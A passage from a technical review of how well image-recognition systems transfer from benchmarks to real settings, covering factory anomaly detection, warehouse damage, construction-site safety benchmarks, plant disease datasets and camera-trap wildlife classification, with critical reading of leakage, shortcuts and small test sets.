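| Method | Pixel F1, same lighting as in training | Pixel F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| MSFlow, the best older method under the training lighting | 21.8% | 9.0% |
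| ISVL, winner of the 2025 competition | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) used a newer pretrained network and randomly varied the brightness of the stored examples. Its average score fell only three points under mixed lighting, while MSFlow's fell nearly 13. Scores varied widely by product. Under the training lighting, SuperADD scored 88.5% on fabric but only 11.6% on cans, and its score on cans fell to 0.4% under mixed lighting. It also often failed to detect that something was missing, such as the contents of an empty vial.

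The new lighting explains little of the difference in results between the two MVTec datasets. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested one method on both and found an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. On the AD 2 pictures taken under regular lighting, the AUROC was still only 68.2%, so lighting accounts for about five of the 36 points lost. This split is approximate because the figures come from a single training run, with at most 12 defect-free test pictures per product and lighting condition.

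Small defects are a more likely cause of the remaining loss. Even on MVTec AD, about a third of the 250 smallest defects scored below a threshold that Liang and Osorio Rivera set from the scores of defect-free products. Natural variation in the products probably contributes too, since heaps of walnuts, for example, differ in appearance.

Simulated changes may exaggerate how much a detector's performance drops in a factory. Baitieva and colleagues added blur, noise, shadows and small camera movements to images from three datasets, and the average AUROC of the eight detectors fell by 17 to 42 points. The same detectors lost only 2 to 17 points on AeBAD, which contains photographs of aircraft-engine blades taken with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle. The comparison is rough because the products differ, but it is a reason to be cautious about the large losses that Efe and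 Temizel found.

### Warehouse items in any position

A warehouse camera may photograph thousands of different products lying at any angle. *Kaputt* (2025) presents a dataset of 238,421 pictures of 48,376 items from Amazon's logistics operations. People labelled 100,267 of the pictures for damage such as holes, crushed boxes and spilled liquid, and found damage in 29,316.

The collection is still partly curated. The camera pointed straight down into a tray inside an enclosure with constant LED lighting, so lighting is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores below. People discarded poor pictures and those with off-centre items. They also deliberately collected damaged items, which make up 29% of the labelled pictures and are surely much rarer among ordinary stock.

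| Model | Information received | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Up to three pictures of the same item | 54.7% |
| Pixtral, a vision-language model | Written instructions | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model | Written instructions and five damaged examples | 57.0% |
| PatchCore with a network trained on Kaputt | Labelled training pictures, plus up to three of the same item | 60.1% |
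| ViT-S, an ordinary classifier | All the labelled training pictures | 94.3% |
| Supervised classifier with few damaged examples | Training pictures of which 1% showed damage | 74.4% |

Of the models tested without training on the dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 56.96%, ahead of the anomaly detectors. Both vision-language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well current ones perform.

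PatchCore's result reflects both a shortage of examples and the items' varied positions. It had at most three comparison pictures of each item, some showing different packaging or damage, whereas MVTec AD supplies an average of about 240 defect-free pictures per category. The researchers examined 50 of PatchCore's false alarms and attributed 42 to harmless differences from the comparison pictures, such as a new pose or different packaging. If all three pictures show a box lying flat, PatchCore cannot learn from them that the same box standing on its end is also normal.

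ViT-S did well because it learned what damage looks like across thousands of products, so it did not need information about how each one normally looks. This training required roughly 25,000 labelled pictures of damaged items. The model still made mistakes on products with designs that resemble damage, such as a printed picture of a hole.

A classifier with an AUROC of 94.3% could still raise many false alarms in a warehouse. At the threshold where ViT-S wrongly flagged 1% of undamaged items, it found 59% of the damaged ones. If one item in 1,000 were damaged, the system would correctly flag 59 out of 100,000 items and wrongly flag 999, a precision of about 6%.

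### From catalogue photographs to real tools

A factory that wants a new inspection system may have no pictures from its own line, but the product catalogue contains labelled photographs. Madavath, Aubeeluck and colleagues (2026), in *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start*, tested how useful such photographs are for identifying carbide burrs, small rotary milling tools that come in several hundred variants. After production, a worker has to check that the tools on each pallet match the order sheet. Two tools can have the same outline and differ only in the spacing or direction of their teeth.

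The team collected about 800 catalogue pictures and trained networks to identify nine head shapes and 15 tooth patterns. They then tested the networks on 97 real photographs, 45 labelled for head shape and 52 for tooth pattern.

| Model | Catalogue, combined accuracy | Real photographs, head shape | Real photographs, tooth pattern | Real photographs, overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, not trained on the tools | 37.1% | 75.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
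| One network trained on both properties together | 85.7% | 86.3% | 59.3% | 52.2% |
| Two networks, one for each property | 91.6% | 88.9% | 60.3% | 55.6% |

Training the two networks raised accuracy by 54.5 points on the catalogue pictures but by only 25.6 points on the real photographs, or 47% of the catalogue gain. Most of the remaining errors involve the teeth, which are much finer than the outline of the head.

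The overall figure of 55.6% that Madavath and colleagues report is probably an estimate of how often the system would get both properties of the same tool right. They describe it as the share of the 97 photographs that the system classified correctly, but 88.9% of 45 photographs and 60.3% of 52 come to about 74% of the total. Multiplying the two rates gives 53.6%, which is much closer to the reported figure. The team could not measure accuracy on both properties directly because no real photograph had both labels.

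An early version of the test gave even higher accuracy on catalogue pictures, about 97%, compared with about 51% on real photographs. The catalogue lists the same tool with different surface treatments, such as coated and uncoated, in nearly identical pictures. A random split put some of these pictures in the training set and others in the test set, so the networks could score well by recognising tools they had already trained on. The team then kept all pictures of the same tool in either the training set or the test set, and the results in the table come from this corrected version.

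Removing colour from the training and test pictures produced the largest improvement, raising the score on real photographs by 22 points. Madavath and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the catalogue's colour grading as a shortcut. But the networks might just have performed poorly on unfamiliar tints, and greyscale would help in either case. The results in the table average the colour and greyscale versions, so a greyscale system alone probably scores higher than 55.6%.

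Colour was not the only problem. Another network, trained on pictures reduced to outlines and edges, separated the catalogue's tooth patterns almost as well as the best system, but did worse on real photographs than the network with no training on the tools. The manufacturer also photographed different product series in different ways, so photographic style is tied to the tools. When the team tried to sort the catalogue by style, they got groups of tools with similar heads.

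The second successful change used information from outside the picture. The order sheet lists the tool that should be on the pallet, and searching only the tools on the sheet instead of the whole catalogue raised the score by 11 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 17). The test used pretrained networks that had no training on the tools, and the team added extra tools to the sheets because each real pallet carries only one type. The gain therefore can't simply be added to the 55.6%.

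With so few real photographs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 10 to 15 points. The test clearly shows that accuracy is lower on real photographs than on catalogue ones, but it can't show whether two networks are better than one. The real photographs cover only seven of the nine head shapes and seven of the 15 tooth patterns. None were taken on the packing line, where Madavath and colleagues expect glare and poor focus to make the drop in accuracy larger. A fixed camera with well-chosen lighting might make it smaller.

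Madavath and colleagues say that replacing manual inspection would require reliability above 99%, although human error on complex inspection tasks is 20% to 30%, according to a survey they cite. They suggest using the system as a first version that passes uncertain cases to a worker, whose answers would gradually provide the labelled factory pictures that the catalogue lacks.

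## Tests on construction-site images

On a building site, the danger of an open floor edge depends on the drop below it. A worker needs a harness on a high scaffold but not on the ground, and safety glasses for cutting steel but not for sweeping up. The site also changes as the building goes up. An edge that was open in July may be behind a finished wall by November, when the weather and the crews are different too.

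Most tests of protective-gear detection leave out these circumstances and check only whether a worker is wearing a helmet, which is easier to label and should be easier to detect.

### Detecting helmets on other sites

In *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures*, Wang (2025) trained an object detector to find bare heads and other signs of missing protective equipment. Forty-two fixed cameras on seven South Korean sites and cameras on 35 workers' helmets produced 85,875 frames. Wang selected 2,297 of them to balance fully equipped workers with workers missing equipment, and added 1,095 images from two public helmet datasets.

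| Test images | Supplied some training images | Average precision for bare heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's own collection | Yes | 92.4% |
| SHCVP | Yes | 88.2% |
| SHWD | Yes | 87.3% |
| HHWD | No | 87.1% |
| SHD | No | 85.9% |

The drop of four to seven points is a poor estimate of how much the score would fall on a new site. Wang split the images at random, so the test set probably contains frames from the same cameras and workers as the training set, which would raise the score on Wang's own collection. That test set also has only 102 bare heads, so chance could move the score by about five points. The public datasets include pictures from web searches, so they differ from Wang's footage in more than the site. Wang had seven sites and could have measured the drop directly by training on six and testing on the seventh.

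Other tests of "generalization" are weaker still. *Lightweight Safety Helmet Wearing Detection Algorithm Based on GSA-YOLO* (2026) reports one on a second public dataset, but the detector was trained on 4,000 of that dataset's 5,000 images and tested on 500 others. It found 79.5% of the labelled objects in the test images. The shortage of tests on unseen sites matters because, according to *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025), surveys repeatedly name differences between sites as a main barrier to using such systems. Rahman, Adebayo and colleagues (2025), in *ISC-Perception*, cite a loss of up to 40% in average precision when detectors move from everyday image collections such as COCO to construction images, but that move is a much larger change than going from one site to another.

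In *Training Data Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Network for Differentiating Construction Laborers*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that most helmet datasets ignore the setting in which people wear helmets. They collected 15,551 pictures of people with and without helmets in tunnels, commercial buildings, earthworks and similar places. Two small detectors did better in these environments after training on the new pictures than after training on SHEL5K, an older public dataset of about 5,000 images. The result supports collecting pictures from building sites, but some of the gain may come from the larger number of pictures.

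Distance may be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar site. On Wang's own test images, average precision was 96.7% for bare heads larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 64.8% for those smaller than 32 by 32. The same difficulty arises with drone images, on which a detector in *Investigation of Unsafe Construction Site Conditions Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2024) had a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 71% for helmets. Small heads are also easier to confuse with other things, and *Optimizing Helmet Use Detection in Construction Sites via Fuzzy Logic-Based State Tracking* (2025) lists caps and hoods among the things that detectors mistake for helmets.

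The evidence on weather and light is mixed. Ding and Luo (2023), in *Personal Protective Equipment Detection in Extreme Construction Conditions*, report that detectors trained on ordinary datasets performed much worse in low light, glare, dust, fog and rain, which they simulated by altering images. In Wang's real footage, poor light lowered average precision for bare heads by only 1.2 points. The simulation may have been too harsh, but the smaller drop may also reflect that Wang's detector had trained on dim footage from the same sites.

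High validation scores can also come from accidents in how people collected the pictures. The detector in *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* scored above 97% in average precision. Its makers combined 7,035 public images with 1,254 selfies and avoided blurred or distant pictures. Of the selfies, 1,234 showed a helmet and 20 did not, so in that group a large face close to the camera almost always appeared with a helmet. A detector could learn to treat such a face as a sign of a helmet, and testing it on images from the same mixture would not reveal the shortcut.

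Smaller equipment is harder to detect than helmets. *Visual Detection of Personal Protective Equipment and Safety Gear on Industry Workers* (2022) trained a detector on existing databases and tested it on 357 new photographs of three people wearing full equipment, three to seven metres from the camera. The detector often missed gloves, glasses and hearing protection, even at three metres. If a monitoring system treats undetected equipment as missing, each of these misses causes a false alarm about a worker who is wearing it.

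### Whether the rules require a helmet

Wang's labels mark missing items without recording whether the worker's task required them. The training images contain 356 bare heads and 1,463 faces without masks. Some of those workers were probably doing jobs that need no mask, but a detector that learned the labels perfectly would still flag them. It would also flag anyone bareheaded in the canteen.

The ConstructionSite 10k dataset comes closer to testing the safety rules themselves. Chen and Zou (2025), in *Are Large Pre-trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?*, collected 10,013 site images and had people mark rule violations. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the rule on protective gear requires every worker on foot to wear a hard hat. It also requires them to wear eye or face protection during cutting, welding, grinding or drilling, and high-visibility vests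 "when required". The dataset can therefore test whether a model links safety glasses to welding, but not whether it recognises where a helmet is unnecessary.

The images contain few examples of the hazards that depend most on position. Kim and colleagues counted 955 images with protective-gear violations, but fewer than 200 with missing edge protection and fewer than 100 each with harness violations or people too close to an excavator, so they trained and tested their model only on protective gear. A model needs examples of workers without harnesses in both high and low places to learn that a missing harness is dangerous only at a height, and this dataset has very few from high places.

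Chen and Zou tested vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT series, on all the rules without training them on the dataset. The models had high sensitivity but low precision, so they found most of the violations but also reported many that the human annotators had not marked. They also located violations poorly, and the overlap between the model's box and the correct one was below 20% of the area the two boxes covered together. A supervisor who receives an alert from such a model may not be able to tell which worker or edge it is about.

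Claims about commercial products sound much better. NYU Tandon's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer* says that DroneDeploy's Safety AI, which is used on hundreds of sites, detects OSHA violations with 95% accuracy. But only about 10% of the images that Kim and colleagues used show a protective-gear violation, so a system that never raised an alarm would still be about 90% accurate on them. NYU researcher Chen Feng adds that vision-language models still struggle with spatial reasoning and unusual cases, and need human oversight.

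Developers can give a model information about the place. *Vision Language Model for Interpretable and Fine-grained Detection of Safety Compliance* (2024) describes a system that recognises the scene when it checks whether workers have the equipment they need. Its test pictures come from building sites, hospitals and several kinds of factory. Recognising the type of workplace may be enough to tell a building site from a bakery, but it does not distinguish the work zone from the canteen on the same site.

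### Hazards from inspection records

*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise a much wider range of hazards. The researchers started with more than 100,000 inspection records, each with a picture and text, from over 50 construction sites in China between July and November 2025. About 820 records they selected from part of the November collection covered 305 different regulations.

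The finished benchmark has 3,314 test items in 19 hazard categories. In 2,200 of them, the model chooses the main hazard from four options, one of which can be "No Hazard". The wrong options come from groups of hazards that experts say people often confuse, such as different faults in scaffolding. In the other 1,114 items, the model describes the hazard in its own words or says that there is none. GPT-4o then compares the answer with an expert's description and judges whether the model was right about the presence of a hazard and how good its description was.

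The table shows 10 of the 15 models. "Category average" is the mean of the accuracies on each hazard category, so rare and common categories count equally. The overall score is the mean of the other four columns.

| Model | Multiple choice, accuracy | Multiple choice, category average | Hazard presence correct | Description quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 53.7 | 60.7 |
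| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 55.8 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 48.4 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.3 | 53.7 | 79.9 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 50.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.6 | 51.6 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 43.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 36.8 | 40.2 | 59.6 | 39.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 33.8 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.6 | 40.1 | 42.2 | 36.4 | 38.6 |
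| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 29.8 | 38.2 | 27.2 | 30.1 |

Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice items, so LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, did no better than chance. Cui and colleagues attribute the differences among open models mainly to size, but the table only partly supports this. Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher overall than Qwen3-VL-8B, which has twice as many parameters, and nearly matched GLM-4.6V, which has more than 25 times as many.

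Plain accuracy is lower than the category average for 13 of the 15 models. Because plain accuracy gives more weight to common categories, those 13 must have done worse, on the whole, on the categories with the most items. The researchers interpret the gap between the first two columns the opposite way, as a sign that models do well on common hazards and badly on rare ones.

Models did best on hazards with distinctive objects, such as temporary electrical equipment and lifting operations. They did worse on scaffolding faults, where the answer depends on a small structural detail, and on "safety management", which often depends on rules not shown in the picture. In one example, the correct answer is "safety management" because the area has no warning signs. Getting that right requires knowing that the rules call for a sign and assuming that there isn't one just outside the picture.

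Models also tended to report hazards in safe scenes. Cui and colleagues examined the worst failures in the written descriptions. Kimi-K2.5, the stronger model, failed badly on 304 of the 1,114 items. In 52% of these failures it described a plausible hazard that did not meet the experts' criteria, and in another 31% it raised a false alarm about a safe scene. The smaller, weaker Qwen3-VL-4B failed badly on 495 items, and in 71% of those it missed a real hazard. On a site, Kimi-K2.5 would therefore waste more of a supervisor's time but miss fewer hazards.

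Automatic marking adds some uncertainty. In one published example, the expert described gaps in safety netting, but the model described tangled cables and an unstable box. GPT-4o still marked the hazard as detected and scored the answer 0.875 out of 1. When two people checked 60 of Kimi-K2.5's answers, their judgments about the hazard matched GPT-4o's in 88% to 90% of cases, roughly as often as they matched each other's.

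Some of the expert labels are also doubtful. The researchers rechecked 60 multiple-choice items that Gemini 3 Flash had got wrong, favouring those that other strong models had also missed, and kept the original answer for 78% of them. These items were among the hardest, so label problems are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark, but they account for some of the models' apparent errors.

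### Why the score is not a field error rate

A score near 60 does not mean that a model would be wrong about 40% of what it meets on a site. Cui and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult pictures. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, write a hazard analysis of each picture, and measured its uncertainty as

u = −(1/L) × Σ log P(word t | earlier words, picture, prompt)

where L is the length of the answer and P is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that it wrote. An answer made up of improbable words gets a high u. Software then favoured pictures with a high u that resembled many others in the archive, and limited the credit for choosing several similar ones. This removed much of the repetitive, low-risk material that fills inspection archives, so a random sample of the archive would probably be easier.

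Other parts of the selection made the test easier than site monitoring. The team preferred clear pictures, and experts resolved ambiguous cases. The archive also comes from safety inspections, in which people presumably pointed the camera at whatever worried them, whereas a fixed camera records a whole yard and a model has to find the one dangerous edge in it. The benchmark is useful for comparing models and finding the kinds of hazard they confuse, but it can't be used to predict how many hazards a camera system would miss in a week.

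The rules are Chinese, and the researchers say that applying the approach in another country would require new categories and expert guidelines. A missing guardrail on a high floor is dangerous anywhere, but local regulations determine whether a missing sign is a violation.

### Differences from month to month

Each item includes its date and site, so users can compare a model's accuracy from month to month. Kimi-K2.5's multiple-choice accuracy was 45.6% in July, 51.3% in August, 53.9% in September, 50.0% in October and 49.8% in November. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46.4% in July, 54.6% in October and 47.3% in November. For most models, the best and worst months were about 8 to 13 points apart.

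The differences between months show that some months' items were harder than others. Different hazards explain only part of this, because the differences remained when the researchers compared only categories that were stable over the period. Different sites, weather or stages of building may explain the rest. Cui and colleagues do not claim that models steadily get worse over time, and this test could not show it. None of the models had trained on the July pictures, so the November pictures were not obviously further from their training data.

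October's figures are particularly uncertain because that month has only 66 multiple-choice items, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points. GPT-4o's monthly scores ranged from 27.3% to 40.0%. Its lowest score may be from October, when Claude did well, because 18 correct answers out of 66 is 27.3%.

Researchers would have to train a model on a site's early months and test it on the later ones to measure how changes at the site affect it. They would have to keep some sites out of training to measure the effect of moving to another site. Cui and colleagues leave both tests to future work, although their dates and site labels would make them possible.

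### Workers' actions and emotions

Some developers want robots and monitoring systems to recognise what workers are doing and how they feel. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?*, Bui, Chodosh and Tavakoli (2026) tested three general-purpose models on 1,000 photos. They asked each model whether each of ten actions and ten emotions appeared in a photo, and compared the answers with human labels.

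| Model | Actions, accuracy | Actions, F1 | Emotions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| Florence 2 | 56.8% | 49.7 | 41.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0% | 46.6 | 46.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 was right about half the time. All three models confused categories with similar meanings, such as working in a team and talking to a supervisor. A still picture may not show the difference, since a supervisor can look like any other colleague and the picture doesn't record what people say.

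The emotion scores measure agreement with an annotator's impression, because nobody asked the workers how they felt. Many of the pictures are also unlike operational footage. Bui and colleagues took them from public datasets and from collections such as Unsplash, a free photo library, where a "proud" or "determined" builder may be a model posing. GPT-4o's 91.5% accuracy on "following safety protocols" is similarly limited, because the question did not specify which protocols applied and the model could only judge whether the worker looked compliant.

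All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so they were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. The hazard benchmark includes two of them, and its results suggest that newer models do better, at least at naming hazards. GPT-4o chose the right hazard in 34.3% of the multiple-choice items and Gemini 3 Flash in 55.8%. The improvement was much less consistent when models only had to decide whether a hazard was present. GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 67.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%, although Qwen3-VL-Plus reached 79.9%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

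## Tests on images from farms, forests and other outdoor work

Many outdoor datasets record where each picture was taken, so researchers can train a classifier at some sites and test it at others, which few of the building-site studies did. Some wildlife datasets cover hundreds of camera sites. The labels are simpler because a tomato leaf with late blight or a coyote gets the same label wherever it is photographed. These tests are therefore good for measuring how much unfamiliar surroundings hurt a classifier's performance, but they seldom involve a human rule like the one about helmets.

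### Single leaves on a plain backdrop

PlantVillage, the best-known collection for plant disease, has about 54,300 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" and "apple, healthy". The collectors picked the leaves, placed each one against a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single camera.

In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained networks on the collection, and the best one classified 99.35% of held-out pictures correctly. When only a fifth of the pictures were used for training, the best network still classified 98.2% of the rest correctly. Mohanty and colleagues took this as evidence that their networks were not overfitting, or memorising training examples instead of learning a general pattern. But the test pictures had the same backdrops and lighting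 as the training pictures, so the networks could still have been relying on a shortcut.

The team also collected 121 photographs from websites, including those of agricultural advice services. Accuracy on these was 31.4%, compared with 2.6% for guessing, and rose to 47.9% when the researchers specified the crop. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The network in this test had also trained on leaves with the background cut away, so any backgrounds in the web photographs would have been new to it.

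In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) looked for a shortcut by reducing each picture to eight pixels that contain no information about disease, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A simple classifier trained on those pixels classified 49.0% of held-out pictures correctly. On handwritten digits, which all have the same plain background, the same procedure was 11.7% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

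Noyan compares the 49.0% with a guessing rate of 2.6%, which assumes that all classes are equally common. But *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) lists 5,507 PlantVillage pictures of diseased orange leaves, so a program that always gave that answer would be right about 10% of the time. The eight-pixel result of 49.0% is still far higher, probably because light, backdrop and camera settings differed between classes, as they would if someone photographed all the leaves with one disease on the same afternoon.

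Noyan argues that cutting away the background does not remove the bias, because the same light also falls on the leaf. The evidence for this is weaker, since a classifier given only a measure of each picture's blur was right 11.7% of the time on whole pictures and 10.0% on cut-out leaves, which is hardly better than always answering "orange". A fuller check would score each model on the original pictures, on leaves alone and on backgrounds alone, as *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) does.

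### Photographs of growing plants

The usual test for models trained on PlantVillage is PlantDoc. Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *PlantDoc* by downloading about 20,900 pictures from image searches and keeping 2,598, in 27 classes. A network trained on PlantVillage classified 15.1% of them correctly. The same kind of network trained on PlantDoc itself classified 13.7% correctly, so PlantVillage's staged pictures were not the only problem.

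Results were better when the team cropped the pictures to single leaves. Three networks trained on PlantVillage scored between 20% and 40%, and the same three trained on PlantDoc scored between 45% and 49%. Networks trained first on PlantVillage and then on PlantDoc scored between 60% and 71%, so the staged photographs helped as preparation. The last two ranges may be too high. The 9,216 crops come from 2,598 photographs, so leaves from the same plant could appear in both training and testing unless the researchers kept all crops from each photograph together.

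PlantDoc consists of photographs that people chose to publish, so it is not operational footage either. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) notes that some were taken in laboratories and that many carry watermarks. Singh and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong because their team lacked expertise in plant disease.

Ordinary networks have not improved much on this test. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained two common networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, to above 99.6% accuracy on PlantVillage. On 252 PlantDoc pictures, the two networks scored 28.6% and 27.0%, which is a difference of four pictures. A much smaller network designed for phones fell from 98.9% to 13.1%.

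General models pretrained on captioned web images do better. Ye, Zhou and Zou (2026), in *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition*, started with CLIP, which matches pictures to written labels. They gave it descriptions of each disease's symptoms and trained it on 16 PlantVillage pictures per class. It scored 93.2% on PlantVillage and 57.0% on PlantDoc pictures from the 21 classes the two datasets share.

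Much of that 57.0% came from CLIP's original training. Before any adaptation, CLIP scored 33.1% on PlantVillage and 45.4% on the PlantDoc classes. Training on staged leaves therefore added 60 points on staged leaves but less than 12 on the other photographs. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different numbers of classes.

Ye and colleagues' model was also much less accurate on tomatoes than its average suggests, scoring 40.7% on the eight tomato classes and 74.6% on the 13 classes from other crops. No other crop in PlantDoc has more than three classes, so recognising the plant rules out most wrong answers. For tomatoes, the model has the harder task of distinguishing one disease from another. Farmers already know which crop they are growing and want to know what is wrong with it, so the tomato score is closer to the accuracy they would experience.

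### Adding field pictures to the training set

Mooraj and colleagues combined PlantVillage, PlantDoc and other public collections into a dataset that labels each picture as taken in a laboratory or in a field. From a balanced selection of about 28,000 pictures, they trained several models on the laboratory pictures, the field pictures or both. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over classes, for an ordinary classifier and a vision-language model from 2025.

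| Model | Training pictures | F1, laboratory | F1, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Laboratory | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Field | 12.8 | 78.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Both | 97.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Laboratory | 94.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Field | 20.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Both | 92.8 | 78.4 |

The plain backdrops only partly explain the score of 6.3. The laboratory collections cover at most 45 of the dataset's 65 combinations of crop and disease, so a model trained on them has no examples of at least 20 combinations and will fail on those whatever the background. Still, a model that transferred well would have scored far above 6.3 by getting the shared classes right.

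Mixing laboratory and field pictures can create a new shortcut. Noyan found this risk in an extended version of PlantVillage, in which 31% of the classes had only field pictures and 48% had only laboratory ones. A model can separate those two groups by the style of the photograph, without using any features of the leaf. The AgriPath dataset has the same weakness when models train on both kinds of picture.

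Mooraj and colleagues examined 12 classes with similar numbers of laboratory and field pictures. After training on both sources, the ordinary classifier had an average F1 of 82.0 on the field pictures and the vision-language model had 82.4. Laboratory scores were around 93 or 94. On eight classes with mostly laboratory pictures, the field scores were 72.1 and 76.6 respectively. Each class had only 11 to 23 field pictures for testing, so small differences mean little, but having field pictures in the training set clearly mattered more than the choice of model. The training and test pictures came from the same public collections, so field scores may be lower on a farm those collections don't cover.

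### How much of the loss comes from the background

Ho-Lam and Nguyen attribute the drop in performance on PlantDoc to the background. They used Grad-CAM, which maps the image areas that most influenced a network's answer, and found that much of the highlighted area was outside the leaf. Such maps are suggestive, but they don't show what would happen if the background changed.

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, measured the effect of removing the background. The study used three collections of rice leaf images, one taken in a studio against a white backdrop and two taken in fields. Classifiers had an average F1 of 71.9 on the collection they were trained on and 43.6 on the others. Each pair of collections shared only two or three classes, so random guessing would have scored roughly between 33 and 50, which means the classifiers had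 learned almost nothing that worked on other collections.

Blacking out everything except the leaf raised the average by 6.6 points. If removing the background had no effect, a change this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. Even if the benefit is real, most of the loss remained. Differences in cameras, lighting and how common each disease was probably explain some of it. The two field collections were also difficult in themselves. Models trained and tested on the same collection had F1 scores of only 61.8 and 63.8.

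Paul's heat maps did not help explain the errors. In a sample of 12 predictions, the networks gave slightly more weight to the picture's edges when they were right than when they were wrong. Twelve predictions are too few to draw a conclusion from, and the edge of a picture is only a rough proxy for the background.

For *MIAD*, a study of outdoor equipment inspection, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 3D graphics software to make pictures of witness marks, which are lines painted across a nut and bolt to show whether the nut has turned. Leading anomaly detectors reached an AUROC of about 99% under indoor conditions. Varying the camera angle, the background or the wear on the surface each lowered their accuracy, and varying all three together made the task harder still. Because the pictures are computer-generated, the researchers could change one thing at a time, but the losses may not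 be the same size on real bolts.

### One disease in each plot

Footage from a working farm can have the same flaw as staged photographs if the pictures for each label come from a different place. For *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026) drove a robot with ten cameras along rows of tomatoes in North Carolina. They collected usable pictures of three diseases, 4,215 in July 2025 and 7,227 in August. Two ordinary networks classified 96.8% to 99.8% of the test pictures correctly. The same types of network, trained and tested on PlantDoc, reached only 59% to 64%.

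Neighbouring pictures in the robot's footage are often less than a second apart and may show the same leaf. The team split the pictures at random into training and test sets, so the training set probably contained near-copies of many test pictures. Sapkota and colleagues say this probably inflated the accuracy, and that telling apart three tomato diseases is also easier than telling apart PlantDoc's 27 classes.

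Each disease also grew in a separate place, with late blight in one field and the other two diseases in separate plots of another. A network could therefore name the disease correctly by recognising the soil, the variety of tomato or the state of the plants in each plot. Training on the July pictures and testing on the August ones would remove the near-copies but not this shortcut, because each disease stayed in its own plot. To find out whether the networks recognise the disease itself, the team would need pictures of each disease from several fields.

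### Animals at familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Ecologists count wildlife with camera traps, which are cameras fixed to a tree or post that take pictures when something moves. Every picture from one camera shows the same rocks and branches in the same place. A network can easily memorise this background, which helps during training because different animals visit different sites. If 90% of the pictures from one camera show deer, a network that recognises only the background and labels all of them "deer" will be right 90% of the time there. At a new site, the memorised background is useless or misleading.

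In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a classifier on pictures from ten of 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures the same cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras. The error rate was about 19% at the familiar cameras and 41% at the new ones.

Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and prevented many errors. The error rate fell to about 8% at cameras used in training, but only to about 20% at new cameras. Cropped pictures still show some features of the site, such as the angle of view and the colour of the infrared flash at night.

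*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a group of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a much larger version of this test. It uses about 203,000 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries, taken from iWildCam, a yearly competition in identifying animals from camera traps. A standard network correctly classified about 76% of pictures from familiar cameras and 72% from new ones. Its average F1 score across species, which counts rare animals as much as common ones, fell from 47 to 31. Accuracy mostly reflects performance on empty frames and common animals, but someone monitoring an endangered species needs the classifier to recognize rare ones.

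Stronger pretraining raised both scores but narrowed the gap between them only from 16 points to 14. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) adapted a large version of CLIP to the same data and reached an average F1 of about 60 at familiar cameras and 46 at new ones. Newer general models have probably raised the scores further, but a higher score at new cameras does not by itself mean that the gap has closed.

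### Whether better ImageNet models help

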